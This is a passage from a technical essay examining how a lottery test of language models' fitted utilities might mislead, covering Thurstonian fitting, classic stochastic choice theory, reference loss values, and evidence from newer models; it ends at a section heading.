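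Some prizes are also hard to combine in a lottery. "You receive $100" and "You receive $0" exclude each other, but American interest rates could rise and a new species could be discovered in the Amazon, so a lottery between those two has to mean that one happens without the other. The questions about sure outcomes don't specify whether the other event happens. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that each model can assume its own baseline. A prize inside a lottery might therefore describe a slightly different state of the world from the sure outcome with the same wording, which would cause part of the error. The money example also requires a fitted utility for receiving $0, and it is unclear whether that was one of the 500 outcomes.

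It also matters whether Mazeika and colleagues added the lotteries to the pool and refitted all the utilities, or kept the sure outcomes' utilities fixed and estimated only the lotteries' utilities from the new answers. In another experiment, on whether models accept future changes to their preferences, they recomputed utilities over both the original outcomes and the new ones. They may well have done the same for lotteries, but they don't say so.

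Both designs put lotteries and outcomes on one scale, but keeping the outcomes' utilities fixed gives a cleaner test because the prediction then comes entirely from choices between sure outcomes. In a joint fit, answers about lotteries also change the outcomes' utilities, so the prediction depends partly on the data it is supposed to predict.

A joint fit can also change the unit. Suppose we start with 500 outcomes whose utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and add 500 lotteries, each a 50/50 gamble between two outcomes picked at random. If the model follows expected utility, each lottery's utility is the average of its two outcomes' utilities, so the lotteries have a standard deviation of about 0.71 and the whole pool has one of about 0.87. If the program rescales the pool to a standard deviation of 1, every distance grows by about 15% and an error of 0.30 becomes 0.35, although the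 model's choices are the same.

### When a lottery shares a prize with its alternative

The Thurstonian formula assumes that the two options' utilities vary independently from question to question. Mazeika and colleagues state this assumption, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* makes it too. The assumption is reasonable when the options are a kayak and a horse, but harder to defend when they are a sure kayak and a lottery with a 90% chance of a kayak and a 10% chance of a horse. Anything that makes kayaks seem unusually attractive on one occasion should raise the value of both options.

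Suppose an agent draws a utility K for the kayak and H for the horse each time it answers, and values the lottery at exactly 0.9K + 0.1H. The difference between the sure kayak and the lottery is

K − (0.9K + 0.1H) = 0.1·(K − H).

This is positive whenever K is greater than H. So if the agent chooses the kayak over the horse 80% of the time, it also chooses the sure kayak over the lottery 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, it chooses the lottery over a sure horse 80% of the time. This matches the independence axiom, since the sure kayak and the lottery differ only in a 10% chance of getting a horse instead of a kayak.

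The standard fit would misplace the lottery given these answers. As in the earlier kayak example, let σ be 0.5 for both prizes. If the horse is at 0, an 80% preference for the kayak puts the kayak at 0.60, and the lottery's expected utility is 0.54. But the lottery loses to the kayak exactly as often as it beats the horse, so a fit to only these two comparisons would put it halfway between them, at 0.30. The error would be 0.24, even though the agent followed expected utility in every answer.

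This particular error disappears for a 50/50 lottery, because halfway between the prizes is the right place for it. Comparisons with unrelated outcomes would also reduce the error. If each lottery had about 36 comparisons, spread at random over 500 outcomes, only about one lottery in seven would be compared with either of its own prizes. But the sampling procedure for sure outcomes favours pairs with similar utilities, so it would tend to pair a lottery that almost certainly pays a kayak with the kayak itself. Comparing two lotteries that share a prize causes the same problem. Both kinds of comparison would be much more common if the lotteries used only a few outcomes, such as a handful of sums of money.

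How serious this is depends on where the variation in a model's answers comes from. If the model misjudges each option separately, the independence assumption holds. Researchers could check by asking the model to choose between the sure kayak and the 90% lottery. With independent noise of 0.5 for each option, a utility difference of 0.06 implies that the model picks the sure kayak 53% of the time. If the variation comes from the prizes themselves, it should pick the sure kayak 80% of the time. In that case, researchers could leave out comparisons between options that share a prize, or replace the variance σx² + σy² in the formula with σx² + σy² − 2·cov(x, y), where the covariance measures how far the two utilities move together.

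## Why a model can satisfy the axioms and still fail the test

More answers per pair, more lotteries and a single scale would fix most of the problems described so far, but one would remain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities only for the utilities revealed by an agent's choices between lotteries (its risk utility, v). The test instead averages the fitted utility μ, in which the distance between two sure outcomes depends on how consistently the model chooses one over the other. The axioms don't cover that consistency, so an agent can obey all four and still have a μ whose weighted averages don't match its lottery choices.

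### A perfect agent with an error of 0.29

Suppose a model has these utilities for three outcomes:

| Outcome | Fitted utility μ | Risk utility v |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | −1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.7 |
| Best | 1 | 1 |

If the noise is equal, the μ column means that the model picks the middle outcome over the worst as often as it picks the best over the middle. The same model can also find the middle outcome exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, which is what the v column means.

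We now offer the model a 50/50 lottery between the worst and best outcomes, which has a risk utility of 0.5. If the model's choices vary over lotteries as they do over sure outcomes, it will treat this lottery like a sure outcome with a v of 0.5. That is 5/7 of the way from 0 to 0.7, so linear interpolation places it 5/7 of the way from −1 to 0 on the μ scale, at about −0.29. The test averages the prizes' fitted utilities, predicts 0, and records an error of 0.29. The model has broken no axiom, since it prefers the sure middle outcome to the lottery because 0.7 is more than 0.5. But a researcher might conclude from the error that the model departs from expected utility by avoiding gambles.

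More generally, μ may be any increasing function g of v. The lottery's fitted utility is then g(Σ p(o)·v(o)), while the test predicts Σ p(o)·g(v(o)). The two agree for every lottery only if g is a straight line. If g bends upwards, as in the example, the fitted utility is too low and the model looks cautious. If g bends downwards, the model looks fond of gambles. For a gentle bend, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the prizes.

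The fitted scale could bend downward if the model's choice probabilities depend on ratios of utilities. Suppose the model chooses x over y with probability v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)), where v is expected utility and all values are positive. The log odds of choosing x are ln v(x) − ln v(y), so a scale fitted to the log odds measures ln v. A 50/50 lottery between outcomes worth 1 and 4 has a v of 2.5, and ln 2.5 is 0.92, but the average of ln 1 and ln 4 is only 0.69. The test would record an error of about 0.22 in the direction of risk-seeking, even though the model always chooses the option with the higher expected utility more often than the other.

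A zero error on every lottery would therefore be evidence both that the model ranks lotteries by expected utility and that how inconsistently it chooses depends on differences in v relative to the noise. A large error means that at least one of these claims is false or that the measurements are poor, but the loss doesn't show which.

### When choice frequencies measure distance

In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner and other psychologists measured sensations by how often people could tell two stimuli apart. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, applied the same idea to utility. Let P(a, b) be the probability that an agent chooses a over b. They call u a utility function if, for any four options,

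P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Such a function can exist only if the probabilities meet what Davidson and Marschak call the quadruple condition: whenever P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). This follows from rearranging the inequality between the utilities. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a converse in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). As they summarise it, the quadruple condition guarantees a cardinal utility function if two other conditions hold. First, there must be enough options to fill the gaps. For example, if the agent chooses b over a with probability 0.6 and c over a with probability 0.8, it must choose some other option over a with probability 0.7. Second, P(x, z) must vary continuously with P(x, y) and P(y, z).

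The Thurstonian fit doesn't impose the quadruple condition when each outcome has its own noise level. Suppose x and y have fitted utilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a σ of 0.1 each, while z has a utility of 0 and a σ of 1. The formula predicts that the model chooses x over y 92% of the time, y over z 54% and x over z 62%. Davidson and Marschak's definition would require the last figure to be at least 92%, because the gap between x and z includes the whole gap between x and y. No utility function that meets their definition fits these frequencies, and the distances in μ depend on the assumption that each utility follows a bell curve. Researchers could look for such triples in a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues report how often preferences form cycles, a weaker check.

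Unanimous answers are also a problem for Davidson and Marschak's theory, because it assumes that no choice is certain. If someone always takes 6 cents over 5 cents and always takes $5,000 over nothing, the theory's definition makes the two utility gaps equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd".

Even when choice frequencies produce a cardinal scale, a lottery's utility on that scale may not equal the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Davidson and Marschak therefore also require the agent to choose the better prize over a coin toss between two prizes exactly as often as it chooses the toss over the worse prize. Given enough options, this condition and the quadruple condition are together necessary and sufficient for the toss to have the average utility of its prizes. The model in the three-outcome example fails the coin-toss condition. If each option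 has a σ of 1, the model chooses the best outcome over the toss 82% of the time, but the toss over the worst outcome only 69% of the time.

This check compares a lottery with its own prizes, which the previous section showed to be risky because a model that redraws the prizes' values for each question would pass automatically. Another result in the same paper avoids this problem. If the agent chooses a over b at least as often as c over d, it should choose a coin toss between a and d over one between b and c at least half the time. When the four outcomes are all different, the two tosses share no prize. Researchers could run this second check on a language model's raw answers without fitting any utilities.

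Davidson and Marschak tested parts of the theory on 17 Stanford students, who each made 319 choices between wagers for small sums. They had wanted to repeat choices, but students in a pilot study nearly always gave the same answer again, apparently from memory. So Davidson and Marschak offered each pair once and counted cycles instead. Random answers would produce about 19 cycles in 76 triples of wagers. The students averaged 10.4, and 10.7 in a similar check on gaps between utilities. Both averages are close to the 10.45 that the theory predicted under some added assumptions.

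This suggests that the students' choices between wagers were fairly orderly. But Davidson and Marschak left out sure outcomes, in case the students liked or disliked gambling for its own sake. So their experiment doesn't show whether distances between sure outcomes match distances between gambles. Repeating questions is easier with a language model, which can answer each one in a fresh conversation.

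Wavering can also arise because an agent draws a whole utility function at random for each choice and maximises its expected value, as in *Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006). Each choice then follows expected utility, but the frequencies depend on how likely the agent is to draw a function that favours an option, not on how strongly that function favours it. If every function ranks x slightly above y, the agent always picks x. The model requires choice probabilities to satisfy the independence axiom, so mixing both options with the same third prize should not change the frequencies. If wavering instead depends on differences in v, mixing shrinks the difference and moves the frequency towards 50%.

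A language model's choice frequencies come from its logits, the scores it computes for each possible next word or symbol. At a temperature of 1, the log odds of "A" over "B" equal the difference between their logits. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* assumes that logits are a straight-line function of cardinal utility, with the same slope for every prompt. If that were true of risk utility, g would be close to a straight line. But the paper uses the assumption to estimate preferences without testing it, and its results give some reason to doubt it. When the researchers added a clearly worse third asset, the models' ranking of the original two remained relatively stable, but the strength of the preference could change.

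The utility test offers only two options at a time, so this effect can't distort it. But a logit gap may reflect how obvious an answer is as well as how much is at stake. A model could be almost certain about $11 over $10 and unsure between a kayak and a horse, even if it would accept a much bigger risk to get its preferred one of those two. The fit would then overstate the utility differences between sums of money relative to those between other outcomes.

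### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Economists have long argued about whether the utility revealed by gambles also measures how strongly people prefer one sure thing to another. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, explain that the theorem doesn't settle this, because it fixes v up to a zero and a unit only if we insist on the expected-utility formula. If EU(L) is a lottery's expected utility, e^EU(L) puts all lotteries in the same order, so it represents the agent's preferences just as well, although it is no longer an average of the prizes' values. The utilities fitted to an expected-utility maximiser's lottery choices could be a similar nonlinear rescaling of its utilities over sure outcomes.

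Many of the economists who debated the theorem after the war took differences in v to measure strength of preference. If someone prefers a coin toss between w and z to one between y and x, then v(w) − v(x) must be greater than v(y) − v(z). These economists would infer that the person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1954 that the older notion of measurable utility and the new one were based on different procedures and did not have to agree.

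Checking whether they agree requires a measure of strength that doesn't involve gambling. Baccelli and Mongin describe one that Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed in 1955. For example, a housewife has a toaster and a waxer, and can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice indicates which trade she considers the bigger improvement. Researchers could ask a language model similar questions and compare the resulting scale with both μ and v.

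Dyer and Sarin (1982), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, distinguish two reasons a person might turn down a gamble: caring little about the extra gain and disliking risk. They compare the person's risk utility with their strength of preference, and treat any curvature in the relationship between the two as an attitude to risk. Suppose that μ in the three-outcome example measures strength of preference. The middle outcome is then halfway between the others in strength, yet the model chooses it over any gamble with less than a 70% chance of the best outcome. On this reading, the error of 0.29 reflects the model's attitude to risk, but it is still not an inconsistency.

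The two measures coincide only under further assumptions. The key assumption in *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* is that the size of an improvement if a coin lands heads doesn't depend on what the agent would receive on tails. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two measures to be identical apart from their zero and unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms alone can't guarantee this, because they concern only which option the agent prefers, not how strongly.

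Whether the measures coincide in people is therefore an empirical question. Krzysztofowicz (1983) was among those who studied it, in *Strength of preference and risk attitude in utility measurement*. Smidts (1997), in *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, compared the measures in 253 farmers and clearly rejected a straight-line relationship. An exponential curve fitted better. Most of the farmers were risk-seeking relative to their strength of preference, but how much the curve bent, and in which direction, varied a lot between individuals. If models differ as much as farmers do, some will score worse on the test simply because the relationship between their measures is more curved.

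Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, got a more favourable result with 47 French economics students. They first used gambles to find a series of sums equally spaced in utility. Each student compared a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs (otherwise 2,000) with a 1/3 chance of a larger sum (otherwise 1,000), and the researchers raised the larger sum until the student found the two gambles equally good. They repeated this from each new sum to get six equal steps. The students then built a second series without gambles, by judging which increases felt as big as the first step. The top sum averaged 26,810 francs with gambles and 30,161 without, and none of the differences between the two series was statistically significant.

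The agreement did not hold in a further 34-person comparison. On average, the students were indifferent between 13,329 francs for certain and a 2/3 chance of the top sum (otherwise 5,000 francs). Expected utility implies that 13,329 francs has a utility of 0.67, whereas interpolating between the average sums gives about 0.45 on the first scale and 0.42 on the second. Abdellaoui and colleagues turned to prospect theory, in which people may weight a probability above or below its true value. Earlier studies had found that people weight a 2/3 chance at about 0.51. With that weight, the utilities no longer differed significantly.

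The two kinds of utility roughly agreed, but only once the researchers allowed for a violation of expected utility. The evidence is also limited because the sums were hypothetical, there were few students, and the results are for group averages, as the analyses of individuals were inconclusive. The researchers note that the first series may match the second because its gamble questions indirectly measure strength of preference.

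### The case for the test as it stands

A match between μ and v would be informative because it requires so much. The scale μ comes from how often a model wavers between a kayak and a horse, and v comes from how it trades off chances of getting them. If a wide range of lotteries all landed close to their predicted positions, the simplest explanation would be that both kinds of answer depend on the same underlying values. Davidson and Marschak's theory requires the frequencies to behave like distances and the lotteries to fall at the right points between their prizes. A researcher who measured v from gambles alone could pass a model whose wavering followed no such pattern.

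For the reasons given in the previous section, this argument is strongest if the outcomes' utilities come only from choices between sure outcomes and the prizes are far apart. The probabilities should also vary, because a model might judge a lottery by averaging its impressions of the two prizes and ignore the probabilities. It would then pass on 50/50 lotteries but fail when the chances were 90% and 10%.

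A failure is much less informative than a pass. An error of 0.29 could come from a model that violates independence, or from one that follows expected utility perfectly but whose μ is a nonlinear function of v. Comparisons between models are ambiguous for the same reason, since one model's lower error might mean only that its μ is closer to a linear function of v.

### Measuring risk utility directly

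The most direct repair is to derive v from gambles and leave μ out. Researchers would pick a good and a bad outcome as anchors and measure v for every outcome between them, using the method that gave Bangkok 0.75 in the traveller example. They would treat the model as indifferent when it chose the gamble half the time. For each new lottery over these outcomes, they would calculate Σ p(o)·v(o) and compare it with the chance of the good anchor that makes the model indifferent between the anchor gamble and the lottery. In the three-outcome example, a coin toss between the middle and best outcomes should match an 85% chance of the best. The error would be in percentage points of probability, so the arbitrary unit of the μ scale would no longer matter.

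Finding each probability by repeated halving need not take more answers than the existing method. Halving the range seven times locates a probability to within about one percentage point. With 20 answers at each step, 500 outcomes would take 70,000 answers, compared with about 179,000 under Mazeika and colleagues' procedure. Answers would be noisy close to indifference, so those steps might need more than 20.

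If the bad anchor is a devastating asteroid impact, almost every ordinary outcome will match a gamble with a tiny chance of disaster, and the values will be too close together to tell apart. Splitting the outcomes into groups with overlapping anchors would help. A model that distorts probabilities would also distort its own v. To avoid this for money, researchers could use the French study's method of equal steps, which keeps the probability at 1/3 throughout and gives the same spacing however the person weights that chance.

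### Fitting the bend

The other repair keeps the answers that researchers already have. They would look for an increasing function h that converts μ into v, choosing it so that

h(U(L)) ≈ Σ p(o)·h(μ(o))

on half of the lotteries, and then measure the error on the other half. Two values of h have to stay fixed, say h(−1) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Otherwise the program could make h almost flat and reduce the error to nearly zero without explaining anything.

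The curve should also be simple. Any two sets of utilities in the same order are related by some increasing function, however jagged, and a flexible one could absorb real violations of expected utility. An exponential curve, which fitted the farmers, has a single adjustable number c:

h(μ) = (1 − e^(−c(μ+1))) / (1 − e^(−2c)).

With c at about 0.85, the curve passes through all three points of the example and places the 50/50 lottery between the worst and the best at −0.38. The straight-line figure was −0.29, so the size of the error depends on the shape of the curve between known points.

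Held-out lotteries can distinguish a bent scale from distorted probabilities. Suppose the model places a 50–50 lottery between the worst prize (−1) and the best (1) at −0.38. Utility could be an exponential function of μ, or μ could already be the right scale and the model could be treating a 50% chance of the better prize as 31%, since −1 + 2 × 0.31 = −0.38. For a 50–50 lottery between the middle prize (0) and the best, the original test predicts 0.50, the exponential curve predicts 0.40, and the distorted probability predicts 0.31. Halving the distance between the prizes therefore reduces the original test's error to about a quarter if the scale is exponential, but only to half if the probability is distorted.

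If a simple curve removed most of the error on new lotteries, the original failure would have come mainly from the scale of the utilities. If the error stayed large, the cause could be a violation of expected utility or wavering too irregular for one smooth curve to correct, and researchers would need the gamble-based measurement to tell which.

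## How the error changes with model capability, and what counts as small

Mazeika and colleagues plot each model's expected utility loss on standard lotteries against its MMLU score. The loss falls as the score rises, with a correlation of −87.4%. The loss axis runs from about 0.3 to 1.0, with the least capable models towards the top and the most capable towards the bottom. (When the model had to infer the probabilities, the correlation was weaker, at −67.6%.)

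The plot doesn't show model names. The list for another experiment based on the same utilities has 21 models: eight Llama models from Meta, seven Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, three Gemma 2 models from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They range in size from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Llama model with 405 billion. All 21 came out before 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

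To judge whether a loss of 0.3 is small on an axis that goes up to 1.0, we need to know what loss a model would get if it placed lotteries carelessly, and what loss even a perfect expected-utility maximiser would get with imperfect measurements.

### Reference values for the loss

Suppose the utilities of sure outcomes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each lottery is a coin toss between two outcomes picked independently. A lottery's expected utility is then the average of two such utilities, which has a standard deviation of √(1/2), or 0.71. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, their mean absolute size is s·√(2/π), or about 0.80·s. This gives three reference values:

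- **Random placement.** If the lotteries' fitted utilities are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the errors have a variance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Then s is 1.22 and the loss is 0.98.
- **Every lottery at the average.** If every lottery gets a utility of 0, the error is as large as the expected utility itself. Then s is 0.71 and the loss is 0.56.
- **Perfect maximiser, imperfect measurement.** Suppose the model follows expected utility exactly, but each fitted utility has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lottery contributes a variance of 0.09 and the average of its two prizes contributes 0.045. Then s is 0.37 and the loss is 0.29.

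For some other strategies, the error depends on the distance between the two prizes, which averages 1.13. A model that values each lottery at its worse prize is off by half that distance, so its average error is also 0.56. A model that values each lottery at a random point between its two prizes is off by a quarter of the distance on average.

| How the lotteries get their utilities | Loss |
|---|---|
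| At random, with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.98 |
| All at the average | 0.56 |
| At the worse prize | 0.56 |
| Exact expected utility, each utility measured with error 0.3 | 0.29 |
| At a random point between the two prizes | 0.28 |
| Exact expected utility, no measurement error, bent scale | 0.19 |

The last row uses the exponential curve from the previous section, with c at 0.85.

The weakest models in the plot, with losses near 1.0, do about as badly as if they placed the lotteries at random. A model at 0.56 does no better than one that gives every lottery the same utility, so a fall from 0.98 to 0.56 need not mean that the model has learned anything about lotteries. It could still have learned something, because if its lottery utilities have a standard deviation of 1, they need a correlation of 0.71 with the expected utilities to reach that loss. Below 0.56, the prizes must be affecting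 where the model places the lotteries.

The best models, with errors near 0.3, clearly pass that mark, since their loss is about 47% lower. But 0.3 is a large error compared with the distance between the prizes. If two prizes are 1.13 apart, an error of 0.3 is like treating a 50% chance of the better one as 77% or 23%. A model that placed lotteries at random between their prizes would have about the same error.

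These comparisons assume that the utilities are standardised and the prizes unrelated. If the prizes' utilities had a standard deviation of 0.5, as they might if most prizes were similar sums of money, placing lotteries at the average utility or at the worse prize would score 0.28 instead of 0.56, and random placement would score 0.85. With standardised utilities but lopsided chances of 90% and 10%, the scores rise to 1.08 for random placement and 0.72 for placement at the average.

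The plot gives some evidence that the utilities were standardised, because its axis ends almost exactly where random placement would put a model. The direction of the trend also supports this. If the fitting program had fixed the noise level instead, more decisive models would have had more widely spread utilities and therefore higher losses.

### How much of the loss is measurement error

The third reference value generalises to other sizes of error. If each utility has an error of e, a perfect expected-utility maximiser scores about 0.98·e. A model that scores near this noise floor might be following expected utility exactly. Mazeika and colleagues don't report e for the lottery test, but their other results give some idea of its size.

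Utilities fitted at different temperatures correlate at more than 0.99, which is a clue to the size of the noise floor. If two fits differed only by random error, a correlation of 0.99 would imply an e of 0.1, and so a noise floor of about 0.1.

Another estimate of the noise floor comes from the correlation r between utilities fitted to the usual sample of pairs and those fitted to all pairs, which Mazeika recalled as 0.90 to 0.97. If we treat the all-pairs utilities as correct, e is √(1 − r²), so the noise floor would be between 0.24 (at r = 0.97) and 0.44 (at r = 0.90).

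The two estimates may differ because changing the temperature tests only whether a model gives similar answers to repeated questions, while changing the pairs also tests whether an outcome's utility depends on what the researchers compared it with. This explanation would fit the finding that collecting more than 20 answers per pair hardly changes the utilities. If it is right, asking about more pairs would lower the noise floor further than repeating the same questions.

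Comparing models gives a third clue. For each model and its four nearest neighbours in MMLU score, Mazeika and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the five utilities of each outcome, then averaged over outcomes. They plotted these averages on an axis that runs from 0.7 down to 0.1, and the averages are lowest for the most capable models. If those averages are about 0.2, each utility's random error can't be much above 0.24, even if the five models have identical values. That would put the noise floor for these models at 0.23 or lower. But errors that all five models share would not show up, and the utilities of lotteries may be less precise than those of sure outcomes.

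The floor for the best models is probably between 0.1 and 0.4. That range is too wide to tell whether a loss of 0.3 is all measurement error or mostly a real departure from expected utility. Researchers could find out by fitting each model's utilities twice, from separate sets of pairs.

### What the correlation can show

MMLU measures what a model can do rather than how big it is, although Mazeika and colleagues describe the trend as one of scale. In their ordering by MMLU score, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters comes below Gemma 2 with 2 billion, and the 70-billion version of Llama 3.3 comes above the Llama 3.1 model of the same size. A model's score also depends on the amount and quality of its training data, and on how its developer tuned it afterwards. Using MMLU makes it possible to include models like GPT-4o, whose sizes OpenAI hasn't published, on the same axis.

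MMLU also uses the same format as the preference questions, in which the model reads labelled options and replies with a letter. A small model that tends to answer "A" regardless of the options will do badly on MMLU, and its fitted utilities will contain little information. This could produce part of the correlation even if capability had no effect on how models value gambles.

Many other things also improve as models become more capable. The correlation between MMLU and average confidence is 87.3%, almost exactly as strong as the one between MMLU and the loss. If confidence and loss had a correlation of −95%, for example, controlling for confidence would shrink the correlation between MMLU and loss to about −29%. Mazeika and colleagues don't report the correlation between confidence and loss, but they could calculate it from the data they already have.

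Many of the models are also related, so they are not independent observations. Fifteen of the 21 named models come from Meta or Alibaba, and models in the same family share much of their training data and tuning. If the plot has 23 independent points, one for each model in the main experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −72% to −95%. If the family ties make those points equivalent to only eight independent ones, it runs from −44% to −98%. A real association is likely in both cases, but its strength is much less certain in the second.

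The most capable models also have very similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute mainly to overlapping training data. If many models learned from the same texts how people talk about gambles, their low losses would not be fully independent results.

Comparisons within a family would be more informative. The seven Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and share much of their training. If the loss fell steadily from the smallest to the largest, differences between developers couldn't explain it. Researchers could also test saved copies of one model from different stages of its training. Either test could show that the loss falls as models improve, but not why.

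### Noise or unstable values

One possible explanation is that small models have stable values but answer more randomly. This alone could produce the whole range of the plot. As e falls from 1 to 0.3, a perfect maximiser's loss falls from 0.98 to 0.29, even though it values lotteries the same way throughout.

Random variation in a model's answers is probably too small to account for the loss of models in the middle of the range, because asking about each pair twenty times averages out much of it. Suppose a model picks the outcome it values more only 60% of the time on average, and otherwise behaves exactly as the Thurstonian formula assumes. With about 36 comparisons per outcome and 20 answers for each, e and the loss of a perfect maximiser would both be only about 0.2. To reach 0.3 through random answers alone, the model would have to pick the outcome it values more only about 57% of the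 time. Some of the weakest models may be that close to guessing, since the confidence axis starts at 60% and random answers score 58.7%.

More stable values are a more plausible explanation for those models. A small model might value the kayak more when the alternative is a horse than when it is a cloud storage account, because the alternative affects which considerations influence the answer. No single utility for the kayak would then fit all the answers, and asking each question more often wouldn't help. As models improved, their values would depend less on the comparison, and the utilities of both lotteries and sure outcomes would become more accurate. The falling rate of preference cycles is consistent with this explanation, although random answers also produce cycles.

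Researchers can separate the two in several ways:

- They can remove the sampling noise. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reads its measure of utility directly from the internal computation of open-weight models, instead of reconstructing it from choices. Most of the models in the 2025 study are open-weight, so researchers could likewise read the exact probabilities of "A" and "B". If the small models' losses stayed high, sampling noise would not be the cause.
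- They can add noise to a good model. If they replaced some of GPT-4o's answers with coin tosses until its confidence matched a small model's, and its loss then rose to the small model's level, noise would be a sufficient explanation.
- They can estimate noise and values separately. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) models choices between gambles with a utility curve and a separate parameter for how sensitive the choices are to differences in expected utility. A noisy model with stable values would have low sensitivity but still fit the curve. A model with unstable values would fit poorly whatever its sensitivity.

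### Understanding probabilities or blending the prizes

More capable models may also understand probabilities better. If a weak model treats "50%" as a vague "maybe", its utilities for lotteries will differ from their expected utilities, even if its utilities for sure outcomes are accurate. At least some models from 2025 can use probabilities in decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of succeeding at tasks and to decide whether to accept contracts for them. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, with utility functions that rose with profit and were risk-averse. This result doesn't show whether the small models of 2023 and 2024 could do the same with probabilities stated in a prompt.

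A model could also ignore the probabilities and average the values it assigns to the two prizes, which is enough to do well on 50/50 lotteries. If more capable models do this more reliably, their loss will fall even if they are no better at using probabilities.

The best way to tell these explanations apart is to vary the probability while keeping the prizes the same. Researchers would calculate each lottery's position between the prizes, where 0 is the worse prize and 1 is the better one. Under expected utility, this position equals the probability of the better prize. The table shows what four kinds of model would do, under the same assumptions about utilities as before.

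| Model | Average position at 10%, 50% and 90% | Loss at 50% | Loss at 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expected utility, measured with error 0.3 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Treats 10% as 30% and 90% as 70% | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Always goes halfway | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Picks a random point between the prizes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The first and last models have almost the same loss at 50%, although only the first uses the probability, but they are easy to tell apart at 90%. If better understanding of probabilities explains the trend, the line that relates position to probability should be flatter in weak models and approach a slope of 1 in strong ones. If less noise explains it, the average positions should be right even in weak models, and only the scatter around them should shrink as capability rises.

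*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) keeps each scenario fixed and sets the chance of a good result at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. It also states the same chance in two ways, such as an "80% chance of success" and a "20% chance of not succeeding". Researchers could adapt this design to test lottery choices. A model that understands the probabilities should give both versions the same utility. A useful control would be a lottery with no percentages ("You receive either a kayak or a horse"). If a model gave it the same utility as lotteries with 10% and 90% chances of the kayak, the percentages would have no effect.

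### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the lottery test on models from 2025 or 2026, but researchers have repeated its first half, which covers sure outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, with a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4%. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 project *AI Wellbeing* studies models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of research on whether models have good and bad states, reports that the coherence of the fitted utilities again appeared to increase with scale. Other work, such as *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), tests the axioms of expected utility directly.

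The closest recent evidence on gambles comes from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and measured the point at which each model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens, 9.49 is effectively risk-neutral. Newer models were also less sensitive to wording and option order.

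The models' written reasoning suggests why. Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer models from seven families and had two other models classify 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Most models calculated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers and rarely got it wrong. The older models more often set the calculation aside because of details in the scenario, while the newer ones tended to follow it. This counts against the idea that models moved towards expected value because they learned to do the arithmetic. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the two older models that also appear in the 2025 study, calculated an expected value in only 52% and 31% of these answers. The 2025 study also required single-letter replies, so models couldn't write out a calculation.

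More capable models aren't closer to expected value in every test. When the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick still valued the gamble within 4% of its expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 became more cautious, and at $10 million they valued it roughly 8% to 24% below its expected value. All the gambles had even odds, so these results can't show whether the models respond correctly to other probabilities.

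A model that maximises expected dollars might also do badly on the lottery test. Suppose the utility fitted to its choices between sure amounts rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in money, so that $100 has a utility of −0.5, $1,000 has 0 and $10,000 has 0.5. The test predicts a utility of 0 for a coin toss between $100 and $10,000. But the model treats the toss like its expected payout, a sure $5,050, which has a utility of 0.35. Its error on this lottery would be 0.35, even though its choices between gambles follow expected utility perfectly, with a risk utility proportional to dollars. A rerun on newer models should therefore report lotteries over money separately from those over prizes like kayaks and horses, which give the model no amounts to average.

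## Lotteries whose probabilities are not stated

In a standard lottery, the prompt gives the probabilities, and the researchers use the same numbers in their prediction. Mazeika and colleagues also tested implicit lotteries, which are uncertain events whose possible outcomes and probabilities the model has to work out. Their example is "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", where the winner could be any of several people. If the model follows expected utility, its utility for this event should be close to the average of its utilities for each candidate winning, weighted by how likely each is to be the winner.

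### A weaker trend

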